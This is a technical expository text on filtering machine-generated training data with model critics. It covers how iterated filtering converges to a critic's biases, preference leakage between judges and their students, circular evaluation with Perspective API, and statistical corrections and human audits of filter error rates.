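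A critic can also worsen a selection that an exact check has already made. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, the best result came from using the critic only on failed runs. When the critic also excluded about 4 per cent of the steps in successful runs, the share of issues resolved fell from 32.2 to 29.4 per cent. Some of this difference may be chance, since separate training runs with identical data differed by about one percentage point.

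### Repeated rounds

If one round works, developers can use the new model as the generator and start again. Song and colleagues did this with four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, each judging its own answers to school maths problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four sizes. Part of the first round's improvement in the two smallest models came from learning to put answers in the required format rather than from better maths.

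Repetition also narrowed what the one model examined could do. The 7-billion-parameter model became more likely to find the right answer within a few attempts at a problem but less likely to find it within many, which suggests that some rare but correct answers had disappeared. The same loss occurred in the earlier example, where training on the most common answer removed the right one for 30 questions.

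Improvement can continue over several rounds. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter model to judge answers about images, using four rounds of training on pairs of answers that the system generated itself. The first round improved average scores by 10 per cent, and later rounds added about 3 per cent each.

These results support a weaker version of the circularity argument. A closed loop can bring a model's writing closer to the standard it applies when judging, but it has no obvious source of improvement beyond that.

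### Convergence to the critic's view

A critic from outside the loop can bring in new knowledge, but it also brings its own errors. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study what happens when a model is trained repeatedly with such a critic. Their theory uses linear regression, in which a model learns a set of numbers, θ, that relate inputs to an output. The true values are θ*. The critic has its own estimate, θc, which the paper calls its "knowledge center". The critic accepts a generated example if its output is close enough to the prediction from θc.

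They prove that the model's estimate after k rounds, θₖ, satisfies

E‖θₖ − θc‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ · E‖θ₀ − θc‖² + sampling error,

where E denotes an average over random samples and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The first term on the right shrinks every round. The sampling error also disappears if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The model therefore approaches θc, and it reaches the truth only if the critic's centre is the truth.

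A stricter critic moves the model's average faster, but towards the same value. Suppose a model writes numbers that average 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and the critic's centre is −0.3. If the critic accepts any number within 2 of its centre, it rejects more high numbers than low ones, and the accepted numbers average about 0.59. If it accepts only numbers within 1 of its centre, they average about 0.05. Training on either set moves the model's average towards −0.3. Once the average is −0.3, either critic rejects as many high numbers as low ones, so the average stays there.

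To follow this over many rounds, suppose that the truth is 0, the model starts at 1, and each round multiplies its distance from the critic's centre by 0.7. After k rounds, the model is at

−0.3 + 1.3 × 0.7ᵏ.

| Round | Model's value | Distance from the truth | Distance from the critic's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
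| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 5 | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 6 | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 10 | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

The error nearly vanishes at round four and then rises towards 0.3. A stricter critic that multiplied the distance by 0.4 would take the model to 0.22 after one round and −0.09 after two, so the best time to stop would come sooner, but the model would still end at −0.3. The last column falls in every round, so anyone who measured progress with the same critic would see steady improvement.

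In this example, the model still ends up closer to the truth than it started. If the critic's centre were −1.5, the final error would be 1.5, larger than the starting error of 1. Yi and colleagues therefore distinguish between a slightly biased critic, which helps at first and then stops helping or does some harm, and a strongly biased one, which leaves the model worse off.

Their simulations matched the theory. Over 60 rounds, with 100 examples in the first and 5,500 in the last, the regression model moved to the biased critic's centre, and it moved faster when the critic was stricter. With an unbiased critic, the model kept improving.

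They also trained an image generator on only 500 images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A second network, the critic, was trained on up to 60,000 real images. It chose the most realistic tenth of the generated images of each digit, and the generator trained on those for 40 rounds. They measured the results by Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated images resemble real ones more closely. With the best critic, the distance fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000 images. Weaker critics brought smaller gains that stopped early or reversed, and training without a filter made the images much worse. The best critic was trained on 120 times as many real images as the initial generator, so the improvement came from information outside the generator.

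The language experiment used a 135-million-parameter model that summarised news articles from the XSUM dataset. In each of 15 rounds, the filter kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with the human-written reference summaries. Scores rose for several rounds and then levelled off, while training on unfiltered summaries brought no clear improvement. Because the filter used the reference summaries, the experiment shows what repeated training can do with an almost ideal critic. It does not test whether a model picks up the mistaken preferences of a language-model critic.

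### Preferences compound over rounds

Repeated filtering affects variety as well as accuracy. If each new model reproduces its training data exactly and the critic stays the same, the probability of text y after n rounds is, in the earlier notation, proportional to

p(y) · c(y)ⁿ.

The effect of a small difference in c(y), the chance of acceptance, therefore grows with every round. In the earlier example, where the critic accepted 95 per cent of one style and 70 per cent of another, each round multiplies the odds of the second style by about 0.74.

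| Round | Share of the second style |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 4 | 23% |
| 5 | 18% |
| 10 | 5% |

Purity stays at 100 per cent throughout.

The decline depends on the critic continuing to reject 30 per cent of the second style. That is plausible if each new model learns how common the style is and then writes fresh texts in it. But if the critic always gives the same verdict on the same text, and the new model writes only texts the critic has already accepted, the critic rejects nothing in the second round and the share stays at 42 per cent. The share also stays at 42 per cent if the developer keeps filtering text from the original generator and never replaces it with a newly trained model.

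Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a general version of this result. They had in mind websites where an image generator offers several pictures and the user picks a favourite, which may later end up in training data. In their model, each picture x has a reward, r(x), and users are more likely to pick pictures with higher rewards. When users choose from many pictures at a time, the next model's probability of producing x is

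pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · e^r(x) / average of e^r.

This has the same form as the rejection filter, with e^r(x) in place of the chance of acceptance. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by an amount that depends on how much e^r varies between pictures. The variation eventually disappears, and only the pictures with the highest reward remain.

They illustrated this with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, their generator produced 50,000 images, and they kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator came to favour aeroplanes, as intended, and produced almost nothing else within ten rounds. In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose, which should have been neutral between classes. The class shares still became increasingly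 unequal over 20 rounds, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A language-model critic that is surer of its verdicts in one dialect or style could similarly favour that dialect or style without being instructed to.

### What fresh human text changes

Adding human text in every round keeps the critic's preference from eliminating the second style, because it restores some of the original mix. If half of each round's training data is human text with equal shares of the two styles, and the other half is accepted text from the latest model, the second style's share falls to about 43 per cent and stays there. If only a tenth of the data is human text, the share settles at about 16 per cent.

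Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar limit. Let λ be the amount of curated data for each unit of real data, and K the number of pictures from which a user chooses. If λ is less than 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence from the real distribution never exceeds

−log(1 − λ(K − 1)).

With K = 2 and λ = 0.5, a third of the training data is curated, and the limit is 1 bit. With K = 4, the guarantee covers only mixtures in which less than a quarter of the data is curated, because users' preferences have more influence when users choose among more pictures. In the image experiment, a mixture with one third curated data preserved variety, keeping the ten classes roughly equal, while the average reward rose at first and then levelled off.

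Using several critics with different preferences is another way to keep variety. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, study a loop that picks one of two rewards at random for each choice. Under certain conditions, the model settles on a mixture of the outputs that score highest under each reward. If the top outputs for each reward score low under the other, their shares of the mixture are close to how often the loop uses each reward. A developer who applied one critic 30 per cent of the time would then find that about 30 per cent of the model's output was the kind of text that critic scores highest.

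This avoids collapse onto a single preference, but texts that neither reward favours still disappear. It also doesn't help much if the two critics have similar preferences, and critics from different model families often share errors. Human text can restore kinds of writing that no critic favours, if people still write them.

### From the idealised models to language models

The theory of curated data assumes that each new model copies its training data perfectly, but real models do not. Kim and colleagues showed that a model trained only on accepted text can still produce text that the filter would reject, which slows the drift. Training can also add other changes, such as the loss of forms that appear too rarely for the model to learn. The fall from 50 to 18 per cent in five rounds therefore shows the direction of the effect and how quickly it could build up, but is not a forecast.

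The theorem of Yi and colleagues also makes the simplifying assumption that the critic is fixed. It does not cover a model that judges its own text, because training then changes the critic along with the generator, and the point towards which the model moves may move too. They also note that their theory measures progress as distance from a single true answer. A request for a story or a summary has many good answers, though a maths problem may have only one.

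The mechanism behind both theories also applies to language models. If a critic accepts one kind of text more readily than another, training on the accepted text makes the first kind more common, and repeating the process with the new model can make it more common still. The size of the effect in practice is uncertain, because the experiments with language models either ran for only a few rounds (Song and colleagues) or gave the filter human reference answers (Yi and colleagues). A direct test would use a language-model critic with a known preference, such as a measured difference in acceptance between two dialects, and run the loop for ten or more rounds. After each round, people or a program would count how much of each dialect the new model wrote.

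## Checking a filtered dataset without relying on the same critic

An evaluation is circular if the critic that filtered a dataset also grades that dataset, or grades a model trained on it. Texts that the critic wrongly accepted during filtering then count as successes in the evaluation. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a system for grading long reports with machine-written questions and answers, calls this problem "circular judgments" and warns that it can arise by accident, for instance when two steps of a project use the same underlying model.

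Suppose the lenient critic from the earlier examples always gives the same verdict on the same question. It filters 1,000 exam questions and accepts 876, of which 576 are good. If the developer then uses the same critic to grade the accepted set, it passes all 876, so the set scores 100 per cent although only 66 per cent of its questions are good. Any consistent critic would give its own accepted set a score of 100 per cent, even a critic that accepts everything.

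Circularity is harder to notice when the critic grades a newly trained model, because part of the improvement may be real. If the new model reproduces the mix of accepted questions exactly, the critic's acceptance rate rises from 87.6 to 100 per cent, while the true share of good questions rises only from 60 to 66 per cent. If the critic's verdicts were unrelated to quality, the acceptance rate would still rise to 100 per cent, but the share of good questions would not change.

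### Perspective API as filter and yardstick

For most of a decade, AI researchers used Perspective API both to remove toxic text from training data and to measure how toxic the resulting models were. The tool, made by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, is a classifier and not a language-model critic, but researchers used it in a similar way. It gives a short text a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and users reject texts that score above a threshold they choose. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 and will close it on 31 December 2026.

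Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied the toxicity-scoring tool. Researchers filtered training data with it in 29 of these papers and evaluated language models with it in 61. Earlier studies had found that it too often gives high toxicity scores to African American English, LGBTQ content and slurs reclaimed by the groups they target. Filtering with Perspective therefore removes more of this text, and models trained on the remainder learn less about it. Grading those models with Perspective cannot reveal the loss, and a model that never writes in African American English may even score better than one that writes harmlessly in it.

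Researchers also used Perspective's scores as labels for training new toxicity classifiers, then tested those classifiers against the same scores or benchmarks built from them. On such a test, a classifier that copied Perspective's mistakes would score higher than one that corrected them.

The model's scores also changed over time, because Jigsaw retrained it without publishing version numbers. When researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic, reducing the number of toxic prompts by 49 per cent. The retraining also changed the ranking of 37 models on another benchmark.

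The evidence for these individual errors is good, but Hartmann and colleagues did not measure how much the loop inflated any model's score. They say their account of the loop rests on qualitative evidence and their literature search. Their counts also don't show how many teams used Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to grade that model.

### Preference leakage

A critic may also favour a model whose output it has never judged, if that model learned from text written by the critic or by a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, which each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students' answers against each other on two benchmarks. They did this with two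 students, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B.

The preference leakage score compares two judges and their two students. For each student, it measures how far the win rate from the related judge exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates, as a percentage of that average. The score is the average of the two students' percentages. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student's answers 60 per cent of the time, and Gemini prefers that student's answers 40 per cent of the time. The average is 50 per cent, so GPT-4o's figure is 20 per cent above it. If Gemini also prefers its own student 60 per cent of the time and GPT-4o prefers that student 40 per cent of the time, the second percentage is also 20, and the score is 20 per cent.

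Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers, using Mistral students and models from the GPT and Gemini families.

| Relationship | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o writes and judges | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | A Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers writes, and GPT-4o judges | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | As above, with new prompts | 22.3% |
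| Same family, same series | GPT-4o writes and GPT-4 Turbo judges | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | GPT-4o writes and GPT-3.5 Turbo judges | 2.8% |

The preference was almost as strong after it passed through an intermediate model. It was much weaker, at 2.8 per cent, when another model from the same family judged, but this may be partly because the judges were older. A judge that chose at random would score about zero, however closely it was related to the generator.

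A low score also doesn't prove that two judges are impartial. With the Qwen students, the score was 27.9 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini, but 1.7 per cent for GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o and Llama may favour similar answers, in which case replacing one with the other would not remove the preference.

The main experiment compared the judges only with each other, so it could not show which judge was wrong. In a smaller test, Li and colleagues used pairs of answers that people had already compared, with one answer in each pair coming from a student of GPT-4. GPT-4's mistakes favoured its student. Its error rate was 17.8 percentage points higher when people had preferred the other answer than when they had preferred the student's. Adjusting the verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points, but paraphrasing the answers did not help.

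Hiding the author's name would probably not help either, because the judges recognised their students' writing no better than chance. The preference seems to come from features such as style and layout. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent.

In most of these experiments, a model wrote the training text, whereas a filter only selects it. The experiment closest to filtering trained the student on the judge's choices between two answers, and the score was 5.2 per cent. A filter may therefore pass on less of its preference than a generator does, although choosing one of two answers is light filtering.

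The easiest precaution is to grade with a model from another family. *DoGMaTiQ* reports that doing this and tying the grading to source documents protected it in a test designed to expose circularity. But models from different families share many errors, so a developer still needs evidence that doesn't come from a model.

### Labelling both accepted and rejected texts

People can check the filtered dataset by labeling a random sample of all candidates, taken before filtering. These labels can be used to estimate both the share of accepted texts that are good and how much good text the critic rejected. Many developers label only a sample of accepted texts, which measures only the first.

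Suppose people label 200 candidates from the exam-question example. They find 120 good and 80 bad, and the lenient critic has accepted 115 of the good ones and 60 of the bad ones.

| Quantity | Count | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good share of all candidates | 120 of 200 | 60% | 53–67% |
| Purity | 115 of 175 | 66% | 58–72% |
| True acceptance rate | 115 of 120 | 96% | 91–98% |
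| False acceptance rate | 60 of 80 | 75% | 65–83% |
| Good share of rejected texts | 5 of 25 | 20% | 9–39% |

The last estimate is imprecise because only 25 of the 200 texts were rejected. If people label 100 accepted and 100 rejected texts instead, and find 19 good ones among the rejected, the interval narrows to 13–28 per cent. To estimate the share of good texts among all candidates, the developer then has to weight the two halves by the acceptance and rejection rates. If 66 of the 100 accepted texts are good, that share is 0.876 × 0.66 + 0.124 × 0.19, or 60 per cent.

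Labellers should see the two kinds of text mixed together and without the critic's verdicts, because seeing a verdict tends to bias people towards agreeing with it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which used a critic to check whether recommended items were in a catalogue, acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the critic's verdict.

Having people judge rejected items as well as kept ones can show whether a filter discards good data. *PADMÉ* (2026) builds pairs of agent runs, each with a label for the better run, and applies two filters in turn. Three people judged 150 pairs from before filtering, and the label was counted as valid if the majority agreed with it, as they did for 110 pairs (73.3 per cent). The first filter rejected 36 pairs, of which 14 had valid labels. The second rejected 10 more, of which 8 had valid labels, and raised the share of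 valid labels only from 84.2 to 84.6 per cent. Ten pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but checking only the kept pairs would not have shown that most of the pairs the second filter rejected were valid.

In a test set, wrongly rejected items can make models look better than they are. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied grammar tests in which a model has to give the acceptable sentence in a pair a higher probability than the unacceptable one. Twelve native speakers had judged each of 1,693 pairs in Quebec French. Gemini 3.8 Flash filtered out 426 pairs, but more than half of the speakers had supported the intended answer in 341 of them.

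The filter raised the share of pairs that speakers supported from 93.4 to 97.9 per cent, so by the usual measure it worked. But the 341 supported pairs it removed were unusually hard for language models. Ten open models were right on them 19.1 percentage points less often than on the supported pairs it kept. All ten scored higher on this version of the test than on one filtered by people, by 3.4 points on average. The filter and the tested models came mostly from different developers, so separating the model families did not prevent the bias.

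Tang and Qu recommend sending rejected pairs to people instead of deleting them. Reviewers would read 426 pairs rather than all 1,693 and recover the 341 that are supported, but they would miss the 27 unsupported pairs that the filter kept.

A September 2026 paper shows how much an audit can leave out. In *DKL*, Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026) taught language models the contents of technical manuals and tested them with question-answer pairs about two of the manuals. Some questions were vague or made no sense without the surrounding text, so the researchers had Llama 3.1 70B rate each pair from 1 to 10 and kept only those rated 10. This reduced the two test sets from 2,694 pairs to 1,867.

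Experts examined 50 pairs from each book and found 24 of the 100 ill-formed. The filter had removed about 71 per cent of those. With only 24 ill-formed pairs, the 95 per cent interval for that figure runs from about 51 to 85 per cent.

Bhushan and colleagues do not report how many well-formed pairs the filter removed, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. If the experts' sample was typical of each book, the full sets contained about 760 ill-formed pairs. By this estimate, the 827 pairs that the filter removed included about 540 ill-formed pairs and 290 well-formed ones. The filter therefore raised the well-formed share from 72 to 88 per cent and lost about 15 per cent of the well-formed pairs. The experts had already identified 76 well-formed pairs, so counting how many of these the filter rejected would have given a direct figure without further labelling.

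Another Llama model, Llama 3.3 70B, then graded the answers, which could have made the evaluation circular. The researchers limited this risk by also comparing its grades with human grades. The two matched on 84 per cent of answers written without access to the manual and 97 per cent of those written with retrieved passages.

### Correcting a raw acceptance rate

A critic's acceptance rate is often a poor estimate of the share of good texts, but it can be corrected if the critic's error rates are known. The earlier formula for the acceptance rate was A = tp + f(1 − p). Solving it for p, the share of good candidates, gives

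p = (A − f) / (t − f).

In medicine, t is the test's sensitivity and 1 − f its specificity, so the same formula is usually written as

true share = (acceptance rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges. For the lenient critic, the acceptance rate is 0.876, the sensitivity 0.96 and the specificity 0.25:

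(0.876 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.126 / 0.21 = 0.60.

The result is the share of good texts before filtering. Purity, the share after filtering, is 0.96 × 0.60 / 0.876, or 66 per cent. Like the regression used for the comments on student programs, the correction cannot identify which texts to remove.

Dividing by 0.21 magnifies errors nearly fivefold. If chance raised the acceptance rate by one percentage point, to 0.886, the corrected share would rise from 60 to about 65 per cent. With 1,000 candidates, the acceptance rate has a margin of error of about 2 points, which becomes nearly 10 points after correction, even if the critic's error rates are known exactly.

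In practice, developers have to estimate those rates too. Lee and colleagues' variance formula includes all three sources of error. If the error rates come from the 200 labels in the table, the corrected share has a margin of about 23 points, for a range of 37 to 83 per cent. Counting the good texts among the same 200 labels gives a range of 53 to 67 per cent. The correction makes the estimate much less precise here, and running the critic on millions more candidates would only reduce the corrected share's margin to about 21 points.

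The correction beats a plain count only if the critic is quite accurate. Even in the most favourable case, when half the texts are good, a critic with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to exceed about 85 per cent. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

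Small samples can also produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four figures corrected with it were negative. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) found that 48 labels per experimental condition were too few to support a corrected headline result.

A safer method starts from the human count and uses the critic only to adjust it:

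estimate = good share of the labelled sample + λ × (acceptance rate for all candidates − acceptance rate for the labelled sample).

If the critic accepts 86 per cent of the labelled sample but 88 per cent of all candidates, the sample was probably slightly worse than average, so the method raises the estimate a little. The size of the adjustment depends on λ, which shrinks towards zero when the critic is unreliable. With 200 labels and 1,000 candidates, the margin of error would fall from 6.8 points for the plain count to about 6.5 with the lenient critic and 5.4 with the strict one.

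### Why labels must match the generator and the period

The correction is most useful when a developer wants to reuse old labels. Lee and colleagues prove that it still works if the share of good texts changes between batches, provided the critic's error rates stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by varying the share of good items in the labelled set, and found that the correction's average error was below 0.7 percentage points. A rival method that used labels more efficiently was off by up to 14 points.

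A new generator can also change the critic's error rates. Suppose 60 per cent of the new generator's questions are good, as before, but its mistakes are subtler, so the lenient critic accepts 85 per cent of the bad ones instead of 75 per cent. The acceptance rate rises to 91.6 per cent. A developer who corrects this figure using the old error rates would estimate that 79 per cent of the questions are good, and would wrongly conclude that the new generator is much better than the old one.

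Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an error of this kind in a comparison of two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The judge was much better at judging Qwen's answers. Its sensitivity and specificity summed to 1.38 for Qwen but only 1.09 for Gemma, where 1 is no better than chance. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

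Separate labels for each model removed the false certainty, but the correction then gave an interval from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. The method that starts from the human count did better. It put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler therefore advises developers to check the critic's error rates for each model before using any correction. Checking two generators takes twice as many labels, so using a critic saves much less work.

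Labels should also come from the same period as the data, because a provider can change a hosted model without changing its name. After Jigsaw retrained its toxicity classifier, the classifier rated half as many prompts toxic in an unchanged benchmark. Recording the critic's version and prompt makes such changes easier to detect, and an open-weight critic lets the developer keep the same version. Even then, the developer needs a fresh sample of labels when the generator or its prompts change.

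### Restoring text that the critic removed

If a critic accepts some groups of texts less often than others, a developer can weight each accepted text by one divided by its group's acceptance rate. Survey statisticians use much the same method to adjust for people who don't respond. In the earlier example of two styles, the critic accepted 950 of 1,000 good texts in one style and 700 of 1,000 in the other. Weights of 1/0.95 and 1/0.70, or about 1.05 and 1.43, make each style count as 1,000 texts again.

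The weights should come from the acceptance rate for good texts. If the 300 texts the critic rejected in the second style really were bad, weights based on raw acceptance rates would overcount that style's 700 good texts. Developers therefore need human labels for each group, and they have to know in advance which groups to compare.

Reweighting works badly for groups that the critic rarely accepts. If it accepts only 10 of 1,000 good texts in the second style, each gets a weight of 100. A common formula for the effective size of a weighted sample divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. Here it gives about 40, although the set contains 960 texts. Training on this set would also repeat the same ten texts many times, including any oddities they have.

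If the critic accepts none of a group's texts, reweighting fails because the weight would be one divided by zero and there would be no text to apply it to.

To prevent this, a developer can keep a small random share of the texts the critic rejects. Suppose the strict critic rejects 120 good exam questions and 360 bad ones, and the program keeps a random 5 per cent of them. This adds about 6 good questions and 18 bad ones, and purity falls from 92 to 89 per cent. Any text the generator can write now has some chance of being kept. If the critic rejects all 100 stories written as letters, for example, about five will still be kept.

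People can avoid the loss of purity by reading the 24 randomly accepted questions and removing the bad ones. The six good ones then get a weight of 20 each to represent all 120 good questions that the critic rejected. The readers' labels also serve as an audit of the rejected texts. However, six questions are a small sample to represent 120, and another random draw could easily have included three or ten good ones. If a single bad text could do serious harm, the developer should use the random sample only for the audit, not for training.

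Accepting some texts at random cannot recover texts that the generator never produces. Over repeated rounds of training, it only slows the loss of a style that the critic scores low, but adding new human-written text can stop that loss.

### Judging by an outside outcome

A developer can also judge the filter by an outcome that does not depend on the critic, such as unit test results or user behaviour. Kang and colleagues, for example, compared their simulated survey answers with those of real people. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on getting web pages cited by AI search tools, recommends that any study with a model judge keep at least one measure independent of that judge, such as clicks.

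According to *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), most studies of generated data evaluate it by how well models perform after training on it. This can show whether a filter helped if researchers also train a model on a same-sized random sample of the unfiltered data. But each comparison takes at least two training runs, and the result does not show which texts were bad or why.

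The outcome measure also has to be independent of the critic in practice. If another language model grades the trained models, preference leakage can distort the result, and if a language model filtered the test questions, the test may leave out the questions that models find hardest. Even a test with exact answers covers only some of what matters, so a maths score would not fall if the filter had removed most of the Welsh text.

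### When people disagree

All the calculations above assume that human labels are correct, as Lee and colleagues state. Mistakes in the labels make a critic look worse than it is. Suppose 60 per cent of texts are good, and people mislabel 5 per cent of the good texts and 5 per cent of the bad ones. A perfect critic would then appear to accept about 7 per cent of bad texts and reject about 3 per cent of good ones. Labelling more texts would not fix this. Having several people label each text would reduce the error, but at several times the cost.

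How much people disagree depends on the task. In the study by Bhushan and colleagues, three experts agreed closely on answers based on retrieved passages, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For longer answers written from memory, the score was 0.66. A fourth expert decided the cases where all three gave different labels.

*SciToT* (2026) presents a dataset of machine-generated queries that imitate people trying to recall a scientific paper. Two labellers agreed with each other less than each agreed with the critic, which marked only two queries in the dataset as irrelevant. That count may be correct, but *SciToT* acknowledges that such modest agreement limits what anyone can conclude about the filter.

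A filter can also make disagreement less visible. In *PADMÉ*, agreement among the labellers was 0.47 for all pairs and 0.69 for those that passed both filters. Some of the increase came from removing faulty pairs, but the filters may also have removed valid pairs that were hard to judge, and a test of evaluators needs those pairs.

People can disagree about a sentence without anyone being mistaken. Tang and Qu point out that speakers may reject a sentence because their dialect differs from the one the test was written for. Taking the majority vote would then label a minority's ordinary usage as wrong, and a critic that rejected it would appear accurate. Recording each person's label and relevant facts such as their dialect lets a developer calculate separate error rates for each group, but the developer must still decide whose judgement the filter should follow.
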